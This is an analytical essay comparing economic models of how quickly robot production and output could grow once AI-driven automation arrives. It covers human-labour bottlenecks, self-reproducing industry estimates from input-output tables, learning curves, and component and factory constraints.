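The result depends mostly on the assumed speed of automation. In Davidson's model, training runs grow quickly, and machines take over a task as soon as a run is large enough, with no delay for building and installing them. Leaving out this delay may be tolerable for software, but a robot industry would first have to make millions of bodies and fit them into factories designed for people.

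The switch from people to machines can't account for all of the growth, either. Growth of at least 10 per cent a year from 2037 to 2100 would multiply output about 400-fold, four times as much as the simple limit allows at f = 0.99. The rest has to come from other sources, such as better technology, more capital or easier substitution between tasks. A robot industry might have the same advantages, but the table's figures are not values of 1/(1 − f).

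The timing is also sensitive to small modelling choices. A second set of simulations in the same post assumes that AI does none of the economy's tasks today and that automation then rises along a different path. With no ceiling, growth peaks at 109 per cent instead of 85, and double-digit growth begins two years earlier.

The post gives regulation and customers' preferences as reasons for expecting a ceiling. State bar associations threatened a start-up with criminal charges over its plan to let GPT-4 advise a lawyer in court, and expensive buildings still employ doormen although automatic doors are common. Most of these examples have little to do with making robots. Few customers would pay extra for a gearbox with gears ground by a person. Safety rules for mines or electrical work could still keep people in some jobs.

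### Machines that take jobs as they get cheaper

In Davidson's model, machines take over tasks when they become capable enough. In the economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), price matters as much as capability. His model gives people an advantage over computers in every job, but the size of the advantage varies. As computers get cheaper, employers use them first in the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, then in jobs where it is larger.

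In the simplest version of the model, computer prices halve every two years. Before machines can stand in for people, the economy grows at 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once they can, it grows at 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months. If some jobs can still be done only by people, and the human share of output falls from 25 to 5 per cent instead of to zero, the economy keeps growing but takes 27 months to double, which is 50 per cent longer.

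The jobs Hanson leaves to humans would stop exponential growth in the simple model of robots and people. They don't stop it in his model because he, like Bara, sets σ at 1, which is probably too high for robot production. These leftover jobs are therefore weaker evidence for this view than his account of how quickly machines could take over the other jobs.

In the version with many kinds of job, he supposes that the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th. Machines could then go from doing 25 per cent of jobs to 75 per cent in four years, if output per person also grew at 22 per cent a year. The human share would fall from three-quarters to one-quarter, halving every two and a half years. This gives a λ of about 0.27, more than ten times the historical estimate. The result rests on two assumptions, the fall in computer prices and a fairly narrow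 spread of difficulty across jobs.

Robot bodies probably won't get cheaper as fast as computers did. Hanson also assumes that new machines are available immediately and never wear out. He calls his estimates conservative for other reasons, mainly because most of the paper assumes that faster economic growth doesn't speed up technological progress. When he lets experience improve technology, cutting the share of output that goes to human labour from 25 to 24.1 per cent shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. A model this sensitive to a small change is a poor guide to what partial automation would do.

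Hanson also mentions a separate extrapolation of world economic history, whose median prediction was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. This has not happened. The model doesn't depend on that date, but the failed prediction is a reason to be careful with growth rates taken from long historical trends.

### If the last tasks are the hardest

Some people who expect AI to transform the world also worry about the tasks left to humans. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky writes that fully automating science and technology would lead to a radically unfamiliar future. He thinks the weakest point of his argument is that AI might automate only 99 per cent of what is needed.

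Automation could also slow down without stopping. Robots might learn to carry parts and load machines within a few years, then take decades to learn repairs in cramped places, where every fault is different. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, notes that the evidence on how much AI saves comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for it. If the same is true of robots, a λ measured today will be too high for later work. This is the most serious objection to the view, because it could hold even if progress is rapid now.

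Automation can slow down a good deal while λ stays constant. If the human share starts at 50 per cent and halves every year, robots take over a quarter of all the work in the first year and only a twentieth of one per cent in the tenth. Exponential growth would end only if automation slowed even more than that. Suppose the human share goes from a half to a third to a quarter in successive years, and so on. The maximum output of a million people then rises from two million robots a year to three million to four million, growing linearly without limit.

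A λ that fades away eventually has the same effect as a ceiling. If it starts at 0.69 and halves every year, the human share never falls below 37 per cent of its starting value, and maximum output doesn't quite triple. If λ halves every five years instead, maximum output rises 148-fold before levelling off. So even if the objection is right, how much growth it rules out depends on how soon the hard tasks begin to dominate.

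Erdil and Besiroglu discuss the objection for the whole economy and find it more compelling than most. If full automation raised world output 10,000-fold but took 80 years, growth would average about 12 per cent a year, well short of the 30 per cent they call explosive. They doubt it would take that long. On the largest plausible estimate they know of, full automation would require ten billion times as much training computation as AI's first noticeable effects on the economy. They think growing investment and better hardware and software would close even that gap in 30 to 40 years at most.

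They also argue that the last tasks are worth the most. If machines take over 1 per cent of the original tasks every year, growth is slow at first and extremely fast towards the end, when the final bottlenecks disappear. The arithmetic is right, but this is the straight-line path again, which assumes that the hundredth task takes no longer to automate than the first. The objection is that later tasks take longer. The argument is more useful as a warning to forecasters that slow output growth in the early years would be compatible with steady automation and a sudden acceleration later.

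The post with the ceilings tests the objection more directly. It puts some tasks in a "long tail" that AI can do only once training runs are a further thousand, million or billion times larger. Each cell below gives peak growth, then the time from the start of double-digit growth to full automation.

| Tasks in the tail | 1,000 times more computation | 1 million times | 1 billion times |
|---|---|---|---|
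| 10% | 59%, 6 years | 59%, 9 years | 60%, 15 years |
| 30% | 56%, 8 years | 35%, 12 years | 35%, 24 years |
| 50% | 75%, 9 years | 45%, 16 years | 37%, 41 years |

Without a tail of hard tasks, growth peaks at 109 per cent and full automation takes five years. A tail can delay full automation by decades, but in every case double-digit growth begins in 2037 or 2038 and continues. When the tail is small and very hard, growth can peak before full automation, because automating the easy tasks raises growth more at the time than finishing the hard ones does later.

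This is a reasonable answer for tasks that more computation would eventually solve. The post gives robotics as a field where the tail might apply, because researchers haven't yet found strong scaling laws (reliable relations between computation and performance) there. Erdil and Besiroglu also say a long delay is plausible in general-purpose robotics. A robot may fail at a repair because its fingers have no sense of touch or its wrist doesn't fit behind the pipe, and a larger training run won't fix either problem.

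Idle robots could help with some of the hard tasks. Their time is cheap, so a task may be worth giving to them even if it takes them 20 times as long as a person, as in Hanson's account of falling prices. For a given growth of the machine workforce, his equations imply that the human share would still shrink exponentially if people's advantage doubled every time the share halved, though only half as fast as if that advantage stayed constant. But this requires robots that are slow and otherwise do the task properly, because using more robots doesn't help if each one ruins the part.

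Experience in making robots would also keep λ up, but probably not by enough. Suppose the human work per robot falls by the same proportion with every doubling of all the robots ever made. If b is the strength of this effect, output grows at a rate g = n + bg, which gives

g = n / (1 − b).

If human work per robot fell as fast as the cost of solar panels, by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, output would grow about one and a half times as fast as the workforce. With a constant workforce, output would not grow exponentially. Experience alone would sustain exponential growth only if each doubling halved the human work per robot.

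Firms can do better than this if they spend their growing income on research and if advances in one field help the others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model both effects in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors makes growth accelerate without limit within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if task automation advances fast enough. For robots, the dispute is about whether it will, and progress in software research is weak evidence about how soon machines will be able to do physical jobs such as relining a furnace.

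## The view that the limit is how fast machines can reproduce themselves

People who hold the third view think that once robots can do all the work, growth depends on how quickly the equipment they use can make more of itself. In the simple model, a robot can supply enough labour to build eight more robots a year, but it can't build them without furnaces, mills, machine tools and buildings, which take time to make.

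This adds a third rate to the two that limit growth in the model of robots and people. Sustained growth is then the smallest of

- p/w − δ, the rate that the robots' own labour allows
- λ + n, the rate that people's part of the work allows
- g, the self-reproduction rate, at which a fully automated set of machines could enlarge itself each year if it reinvested all its output.

Under full automation the second limit disappears, and the first is usually so high that only g matters.

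### An economy with two goods

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate g. Suppose an economy contains only robots and machine tools, and nothing wears out. Making one robot a year occupies half a robot and three machine tools, while making one machine tool a year occupies half a robot and one machine tool. An economy with 100 robots and 300 machine tools can divide them as follows.

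| Product | Made in a year | Robots occupied | Machine tools occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 50 | 25 | 150 |
| Machine tools | 150 | 75 | 150 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 300 |

A year later there are 150 robots and 450 machine tools. Both have grown by 50 per cent, so their ratio is unchanged and the economy can repeat this every year, doubling about every 20 months. No other plan can keep growth above 50 per cent for long. If the economy made only machine tools, it would have two-thirds more of them after a year but too few robots to use them all.

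The growth rate depends on the recipes for the two goods and not on the number of machines at the start, but the starting proportions do matter for a while. An economy with 300 robots and 100 machine tools has the same total number of machines, but most of its robots have no tools to work with. Its best plan is to make no robots for three years and use every tool to make more tools, which gives it 200 tools after one year, 400 after two and 800 after three. Only then is the ratio of robots to tools close enough to one to three for both to grow together.

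### The same calculation for 398 industries

Binder made this calculation with real data in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series he posted as djbinder. (He trained as a physicist and works for the funder Coefficient Giving.) He started from the 2017 US input-output tables, which cover 398 industries, and added figures for each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out. Each industry's output has to cover the materials and parts that other industries use up, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment. Binder looked for the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together with nothing left over for households.

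If there were only one industry, the answer would be

g = (1 − m − d) / q.

For each dollar of yearly output, m is the spending on materials and parts, d is the spending on replacements, and q is the value of the equipment and buildings in use. If m is 0.50, d is 0.05 and q is 0.75, then the continuous growth rate g is 0.6 a year, and the industry doubles every 14 months.

Binder modelled replacing the workers in every industry with robots and computer chips. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000. Working around the clock at jobs that pay people $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. For the computing needed to replace human thinking, he used an estimate that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second. On that estimate, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could replace more than a hundred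 workers. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years.

| How much plants run | If labour were free | With robots and chips | With robots and chips at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At full capacity in present shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the year | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

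The first two columns are nearly the same because robots and chips are a small part of everything that the economy has to build.

In his August 2026 article, Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. His own table doesn't support this, because the doubling time rises by 70 to 80 per cent. The tenfold test may also not be severe enough, since plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000. Even so, a doubling time of two years is much closer to Binder's one year than to the decades that present economies take.

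Industry doesn't already grow like this because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would make little sense because nobody would be available to staff them. Automation removes that obstacle, so owners can put far more of the output back into machines.

### Delays and saving

A half-built factory produces nothing. When an economy doubles every ten months, materials that go into a two-year construction project are tied up for more than two doublings before they are useful. The same delay therefore means much more lost growth in a fast economy than in a slow one.

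To see how this works, suppose that machines make new machines at a rate r, but each new machine starts work only after a delay of τ years. The growth rate then satisfies

g = r × e^(−gτ).

With r = 0.8 and no delay, g is 0.8. A one-year delay lowers it to 0.49. If the machines then became twice as productive, g would rise to only 0.75, because the same delay holds back growth more when growth is faster. At high growth rates, shortening the delay helps more than reducing the cost of building.

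Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders add materials gradually, so the average delay between adding material and opening the factory is only about half the construction time. Binder finds that average delays of two years for buildings and half a year for equipment would lengthen the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.5 years. He expects robot crews to build faster. With average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and an allowance for costlier mining and energy, an economy that runs around the clock doubles in 1.2 years. It would double in nine months if its plants never stopped at all, and the figure of about one year comes from these two results.

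All of these figures assume that owners reinvest everything. Using a standard economic model of how much people save instead, Binder gets doubling times of 2.2 years and 1.2 years for the same two cases. He thinks competition would push saving up. If two countries start out equal and can each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the other after two years. This is a good argument for countries preparing for war, but a weaker one for companies whose shareholders want dividends.

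In 1945, the economist Wassily Leontief used the same input-output method to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder also gets similar growth rates from the input-output tables of other rich countries. But in his fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output would be 16 times what it is now. Statisticians have never recorded an economy like that, and prices from 2017 are a poor guide to what machinery would cost at that scale.

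Growth could also exceed these figures, since present methods suit an economy where labour is expensive. A later part of the series lets the methods change but allows only technology that exists or once existed. Factories with no human staff can do without offices, and badly run plants can copy the best ones. Firms can also build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because there is little point in a machine that lasts 30 years when everything else doubles each year. Some old methods become attractive again, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each tonne of steel. With changes like these, Binder's central estimate of g is between 1 and 2 a year, or four to eight months per doubling. He considers some of the changes much more certain than others. A site without human workers plainly needs no offices, but how flimsy a machine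 can be is a question for engineers, and his estimates of that are rough.

### Starting from almost nothing

A doubling time of one year means little to a country with hardly any robots. To estimate how long the start would take, *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes an automated sector that begins with no equipment. Investors in the existing economy feed it a steady share of national output, and it reinvests everything it makes. If K is the value of its equipment, Y is the yearly output of the existing economy and s is the share of that output that goes to the new sector, then

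dK/dt = gK + sY.

The first term is the sector's own growth and the second is the investment from outside. Starting from zero, the equipment after t years is worth

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of equipment, this happens when K = kY. Solving for the time gives

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s).

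Binder sets k to about 3, its value for the present US economy. The table shows the formula's results for three self-reproduction rates.

| Share of output invested (s) | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |

Americans now put about 13 per cent of national output into buildings, equipment and housing, so this is roughly the most they could divert. If they diverted all of it, Binder calculates that output would first double after about five years. If they diverted only 0.1 per cent of national output, it would take about twelve. Cutting investment by more than 99 per cent therefore delays the doubling by seven or eight years. Investment matters so little because the sector makes most of its own equipment. In the 13 per cent case with g = 0.6, investors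 have directly supplied only about a fifth of the equipment by the time output doubles.

The formula probably underestimates the speed of growth a little. A sector that can expand its equipment by 60 per cent a year must produce at least 60 cents of output a year for each dollar of equipment, so it can't need three dollars of equipment per dollar of annual output. If it needs 1.7 dollars instead, the first doubling takes 3.6 years at 13 per cent and 11.5 years at 0.1 per cent.

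Binder also modelled the transition industry by industry, using a coarser table of 71 industries. The United States has the wrong mix of buildings and equipment, much like the economy with too many robots and too few tools. It has plenty of houses, shops and hospitals, but few plants that make machinery. The model assumes a planner who directs all investment towards growth and keeps consumption at its present level. In the model, machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already a large industry and need a lot of equipment to expand.

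If plants run around the clock, utilities first double after 2.4 years, then again after another 1.4 years and a third time 1.1 years later. Construction delays lengthen the first doubling to about four years. Converting existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and houses are poorly suited to manufacturing. The number of robots passes 20 million around year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight.

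No real economy has a planner who makes every investment correctly from the first day, and Binder accepts that investors might be slow to start. But under the simple formula, a slow start would delay growth without changing its eventual rate, provided that the machines can do without people.

### Two rougher estimates of a year

In Forethought's research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar doubling time with much less data. They assumed that cheap and very capable AI controls robots with today's bodies.

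Davidson and Hadshar first compared what factories produce with what factories are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of equipment and buildings they used. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing would double in about two years. They then made several corrections. Complex factories take more than a year to build, which slows growth a little. The calculation also leaves out labour, which makes up about half the cost of new equipment, but they expect running factories day and night to more than make up for this. Very good management by AI might speed up growth by a factor of two to four. With these corrections, they estimate that manufacturing would double in a year or less.

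Their other estimate is based on how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that does six times as much work would earn $240,000 a year, so if it costs $100,000 it pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. Doubling the number of robots in one year would require building a whole new factory in that year, which raises this part of the cost tenfold. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive, if possible at all. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. Savings on human office work and management, which might be half the cost of a robot, bring it back to about a year.

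The payback method values a robot's labour at today's wages, which would collapse if robots became plentiful. Factories rather than labour would then be scarce, and only the factory method measures how fast factories can multiply. Davidson and Hadshar give the payback method less weight, which seems right. But the factory method's $5.4 of equipment leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories need. Binder's tables include them, so his estimate is better evidence than either method's, although it's reassuring that the estimates don't differ by much.

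Davidson and Hadshar put the first doublings at about a year in their main text but, somewhat inconsistently, at "a few years" at the end of an appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots of all kinds most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each had periods of doubling about every two years.

### Doublings that get shorter

Each time the cost of robots halved, their growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar guess that each halving would take one to five doublings of the total number of robots made. They base this on learning curves, which relate a product's cost to the total amount produced.

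| Field | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish the data behind it.

Suppose costs halve after every three doublings, as in the whole economy, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the three after that take nine months, and so on. These times add up to six years, so in theory the number of robots becomes infinite by then. If costs halved after every five doublings, this would take ten years.

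Robots could not keep doubling ever faster. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ robots if each used as much power as a human body. That is a billion times more robots than people have made so far. If their middle estimate of the learning curve held up to that number, robots would by then double in a few hours. They don't treat this as a forecast, and instead use biology to estimate an upper limit on speed. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so they suggest a limit of days or weeks for robots.

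Delays would probably keep growth slower than the learning curves imply. If machines became a thousand times as productive as in Binder's around-the-clock case, they would double in about eight hours if they could start work immediately, but in 16 days if each still needed three months before starting. Experience would no doubt shorten the delay as well, but a cost curve doesn't measure how fast concrete hardens. The curves also come from industries that grew by far less than a factor of a billion. Davidson and Hadshar add that a single kind of equipment with a worse curve could hold back all the others.

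The argument is more convincing for a few doublings than for 30. Over ten doublings, a moderate learning curve would make robots about ten times as easy to build, which seems possible given how far the price of solar panels has fallen.

### The cost of an artificial worker

Erdil and Besiroglu ask how cheap an artificial worker would have to be for the whole economy to grow by more than 30 per cent a year. In their model, output depends on labour and capital. Labour includes both people and AI systems that can do the same work, and the economy can use its savings to make more AI workers or more capital. There is no technological progress. If C is the cost of building an AI system that does one average worker's job, and s is the share of income that people save, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year when

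C ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

The exponent comes from labour's share of income, which they set at 0.7. A cheaper worker helps in proportion to C^0.7, so 10/7 appears when the equation is solved for C. If wear is small, their equations imply a growth rate of roughly

0.3 × s × ($150,000/C)^0.7.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate C at about $15,000, using 2023 prices for computer hardware and the same figure for the brain's computing power that Binder uses. The condition then holds if people save at least 20 per cent of their income, a rate that is ordinary for a Western country and low for China or Singapore. They calculate that delays of a few years between investing and having the new workers would reduce growth only slightly.

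However, the $15,000 covers only computing. If each artificial worker also needed a $100,000 robot that did one person's job, growth would be about 7 per cent a year at the same rate of saving. With a $30,000 robot that did the work of four people, as in Binder's central case, the cost per worker would fall to around $11,000, including the computers, and growth would be about 37 per cent a year. A robot's price matters much more here than in Binder's calculation, mainly because people save only a fifth of their income. Night work also matters, because each extra shift lowers the cost per worker.

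### Robots that people make and robots that robots make

The models so far begin with full automation. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) instead adds robots made by robots to a growing number made by people. It counts only working humanoids and keeps the two sources separate.

In the first source, people organise production, as they do now, and growth depends on investment, factories and demand. Zaccone and colleagues set the number of humanoids at 10,000 in 2025 and one billion in 2050, and chose a curve to connect the two. The curve closely fits the points in between, but they took the timing of those points from a forecast for the United States by the bank Morgan Stanley and scaled it up to the world. As they point out, the good fit shows only that the equation can reproduce the bank's forecast.

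The second source is hypothetical. Each working robot contributes to making r new robots a year, and a fraction δ of the robots retire. The contribution can change as robots become more numerous. If a is the number of robots in billions and κ measures this change, robots multiply by their own efforts when

(r/δ) × e^(κa) > 1.

If κ is zero, this means that robots make new robots faster than old ones retire. A robot that lasts ten years has to contribute more than a tenth of a new robot each year. In the simple model of robots and people, p/w has to exceed δ for the same reason.

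If κ isn't zero, growth also depends on how many robots there are. Suppose robots last ten years and each at first helps build a fifth of a robot a year, so r/δ is 2. If κ is −0.1, perhaps because good sites and materials become scarce, the number of robots levels off at 6.9 billion. If κ is positive, robots help one another, and a large population can keep growing where a small one would shrink. With r/δ at 0.9 and κ at 0.1, robots without human help would die out if there were fewer than about a billion of them and multiply if there were more.

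Zaccone and colleagues used both sources to estimate when there would be as many robots as people, replacing r and δ with a single net rate at which robots add to their own number after subtracting retirements.

| Robots' own net contribution | Change as robots multiply (κ) | Robots equal people in |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Not by 2100 |
| 4% a year from 2050 | −0.05 | About 2100 |
| 4% a year from 2050 | 0 | About 2090 |
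| 4% a year from 2050 | +0.05 | About 2083 |
| 27% a year from 2035 | 0 | 2050 |

If only humans organised production, there would be about four billion robots and ten billion people in 2100. The last row is a deliberately extreme test in which humanoids match the human population by 2050. Their number would have to grow by an average of 73.5 per cent a year for 25 years.

The dates depend heavily on the inputs. Zaccone and colleagues tried 4,096 combinations of starting numbers, robot lifetimes, start dates and values of κ, leaving out human-organised production once robots begin to contribute. For robots to equal people by 2100, each robot had to contribute about 0.1 to 0.34 new robots a year. Robot lifetime affected this required rate most, and the number of humanoids in 2025 hardly affected it.

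These rates are far lower than Binder's. If robots could increase their own number by 60 per cent a year from 2035, when the fitted curve reaches 13 million, they would outnumber people by about 2046 even if people stopped making robots. The two models can still be compatible, because Binder calculates a rate from data on equipment, whereas Zaccone and colleagues calculate the rate that a given date would require and have no production data to show which rate is realistic. Their threshold is useful because someone could eventually measure it by recording how many robots are taken out of service and how much of the work in robot factories is done by robots.

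### If people still do a twentieth of the work

Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, a claim about technology rather than economics. This is largely fair, but his own forecast depends equally on a claim about technology. A forum member who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder about the series, thinks Binder's analyses show that fast growth is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

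Suppose some human work remains in the economy with two goods, so that making each robot or machine tool also takes a tenth of a worker-year from a person. Starting with 100 robots and 300 tools, the economy makes 200 machines in the first year and needs 20 people. It needs 30 people in the second year and 45 in the third. With 1,000 people, it can grow at 50 per cent a year for almost ten years, and for most of that time the growth rate would not show that people were necessary. After that, output stays at 10,000 machines a year.

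To keep growing at the full self-reproduction rate, an industry has to reduce the human share of its work at the same rate. With g at 0.6 and a constant workforce, that share has to halve every 14 months. If better machines cut the doubling time to four to eight months, the human share would have to halve in that time too.

Needing people for some of the work would cause little trouble at the start of Binder's transition. Suppose there are 300 million robots by year eight, each doing the work of four people. If people still had to do 5 per cent of the total work, the industry would need about 63 million workers, more than a third of the US labour force. Finding that many would be hard, but conceivable during an investment boom. After the number of robots had doubled twice more, the industry would need 250 million workers, more than the country has.

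In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, if people always had to supply 5 per cent of the labour, AI could enlarge the workforce at most 20-fold. Capital could still grow after that, but each doubling would raise output by only 23 per cent, so growth would fade. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI systems can replace people at every job. Without that assumption, their cost condition no longer guarantees lasting growth, because some jobs would still need people however cheap AI workers became.

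The effect on Zaccone and colleagues' model is smaller than one might expect. Their robot-made channel grows with the number of robots and has no term for human labour, so it amounts to full automation. But equalling the human population is a fixed target, so it doesn't require endless doubling. If ten billion robots last ten years each, a billion must be replaced every year. At half a worker-year per robot and a human share of 5 per cent, each robot takes about 50 hours of human work, so 25 million people could maintain the total. China and the United States could supply that many workers between them, but not enough for the number of robots to keep doubling every year.

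## The view that factories, components and raw materials run short first

People who hold this view expect shortages of factories, components or raw materials to limit robot production well before human labour does, and before the robots' own labour contributes much. For example, making 500,000 humanoids a year would use every high-precision planetary gearbox the world now makes in a year. At half a worker-year per robot, it would also take about 250,000 people along the whole supply chain, but finding that many would not be hard.

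Some shortages only delay growth. For example, output may stall until a new factory opens, then grow as fast as it would have without the shortage. Other shortages slow growth permanently by making every doubling take longer. A shortage ends growth only if something runs out and nothing can replace it.

### Present output and demand shocks

The most detailed evidence on early shortages comes from Denain and Rivière, who estimated the 2025 production of five types of robot and how fast it had grown since 2022.

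| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable than the one for humanoids because customers already use four-legged robots for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers also sell four-legged models for as little as $1,600, more than 90 per cent below the prices of the US firm Boston Dynamics. Robot arms are a mature product, and factories were already making hundreds of thousands of them in the 1990s. If the trends continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but Denain and Rivière consider that figure much more speculative than the others.

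Trends like these could change abruptly if robots became able to do most manual work. To see how much faster factories might then expand, Denain and Rivière looked at how production of other complicated goods grew when demand suddenly rose. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after the demand shock. The last column divides the factor after the shock by the factor before it.

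| Product | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

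They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. Applied to robots, this range would give doubling times of five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for the mature types.

For humanoids, they suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when output has reached 200,000 a year and its growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives growth of 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year. After three years at that pace, the world would be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

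Six cases is a small sample, and it is hard to know whether robot production would grow faster or slower than they suggest. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to their buyers than tanks were, so more money would go into solving each problem. But wartime governments could order car companies to make tanks, and no government is likely to do that for humanoids in peacetime. Synthetic rubber had both funding and government direction, and still took four years to become an industry.

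### Factories and the people in them

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai began trial production eight months after builders broke ground. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months to build with unlimited money, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more. Companies there could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to 10 months. Ford converted three million square feet of factory space in Louisville to make electric vehicles in eight to 10 months.

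These times delay growth at the start. They needn't slow it later, because companies can build any number of factories at once.

To estimate how many factories it would take to make ten million humanoids a year, Denain and Rivière used Agility's 70,000-square-foot RoboFab. At 60 per cent of its planned output, RoboFab would make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, though it currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year in total. At 0.09 per square foot, ten million a year would require about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take 40,000 construction workers, at 2,000 per plant. Running them would take about 40,000 workers if they resembled battery factories, or two to three times as many if they resembled car factories.

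That gives between 40,000 and 120,000 factory workers. If each works 2,000 hours a year, the labour per robot is

40,000 × 2,000 / 10 million = 8 hours

at the low end and 24 hours at the high end.

Twenty-four hours of labour is far less than the 100 to 170 hours that Agility's own plans imply. Denain and Rivière expect economies of scale to reduce the labour, but going from 170 hours to 24 would be a cut of about 86 per cent. That may happen, since RoboFab is a small early plant, but nobody has yet achieved such a cut.

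Both estimates also cover only robot assembly plants. If the whole supply chain takes half a worker-year per robot, or about 1,000 hours, then assembly, at 8 to 24 hours, is 1 to 2.5 per cent of the work. Making ten million robots a year would then need five million workers, and at that scale it is not obvious that parts would run short before labour.

### Gearboxes

If the world can make C units of a component each year and each robot needs c of them, then

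maximum output = C / c.

Factories worldwide make about three million high-precision planetary gearboxes a year, and a typical humanoid uses six, so there are enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. The table gives Denain and Rivière's limits for the scarcest components, assuming that robot makers buy the entire world supply. They would have to share it with other buyers, so the true limits are lower, although public data probably miss some production.

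| Component | Humanoids per year | Quadrupeds per year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary gearboxes, for joints that bear heavy loads | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal gearboxes, often for elbows | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave gears, for wrists and other tight spaces | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
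| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | – |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | – |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

Most other parts are plentiful. Factories make seven billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1 per cent of them.

The limit on production depends on the robot's design as well as on the supply of parts. Denain and Rivière assume a fairly cheap humanoid with simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers did the same, each robot could need at least three times as many gearboxes as the simpler design. The finger gearboxes are also much smaller than those suppliers now make for other joints. But warehouse work doesn't require such complex hands, and a simple gripper can do a lot with good software.

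Gearbox makers can expand more easily than chip makers because they work to micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on present plans. They think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Many of the new suppliers are Chinese firms that accept low profits and work close to their customers, which helps them improve quickly.

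They consider factories and components together to estimate how fast the world could be making robots at the end of 2030 if the shock came three years earlier.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Would strain supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million a year | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

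The humanoid range is lower than the 10 to 30 million estimated from past demand shocks, mainly because building factories would take up much of 2028. Drone production can increase sooner. Ukrainian workshops began making drones without purpose-built factories, and output passed two million a year.

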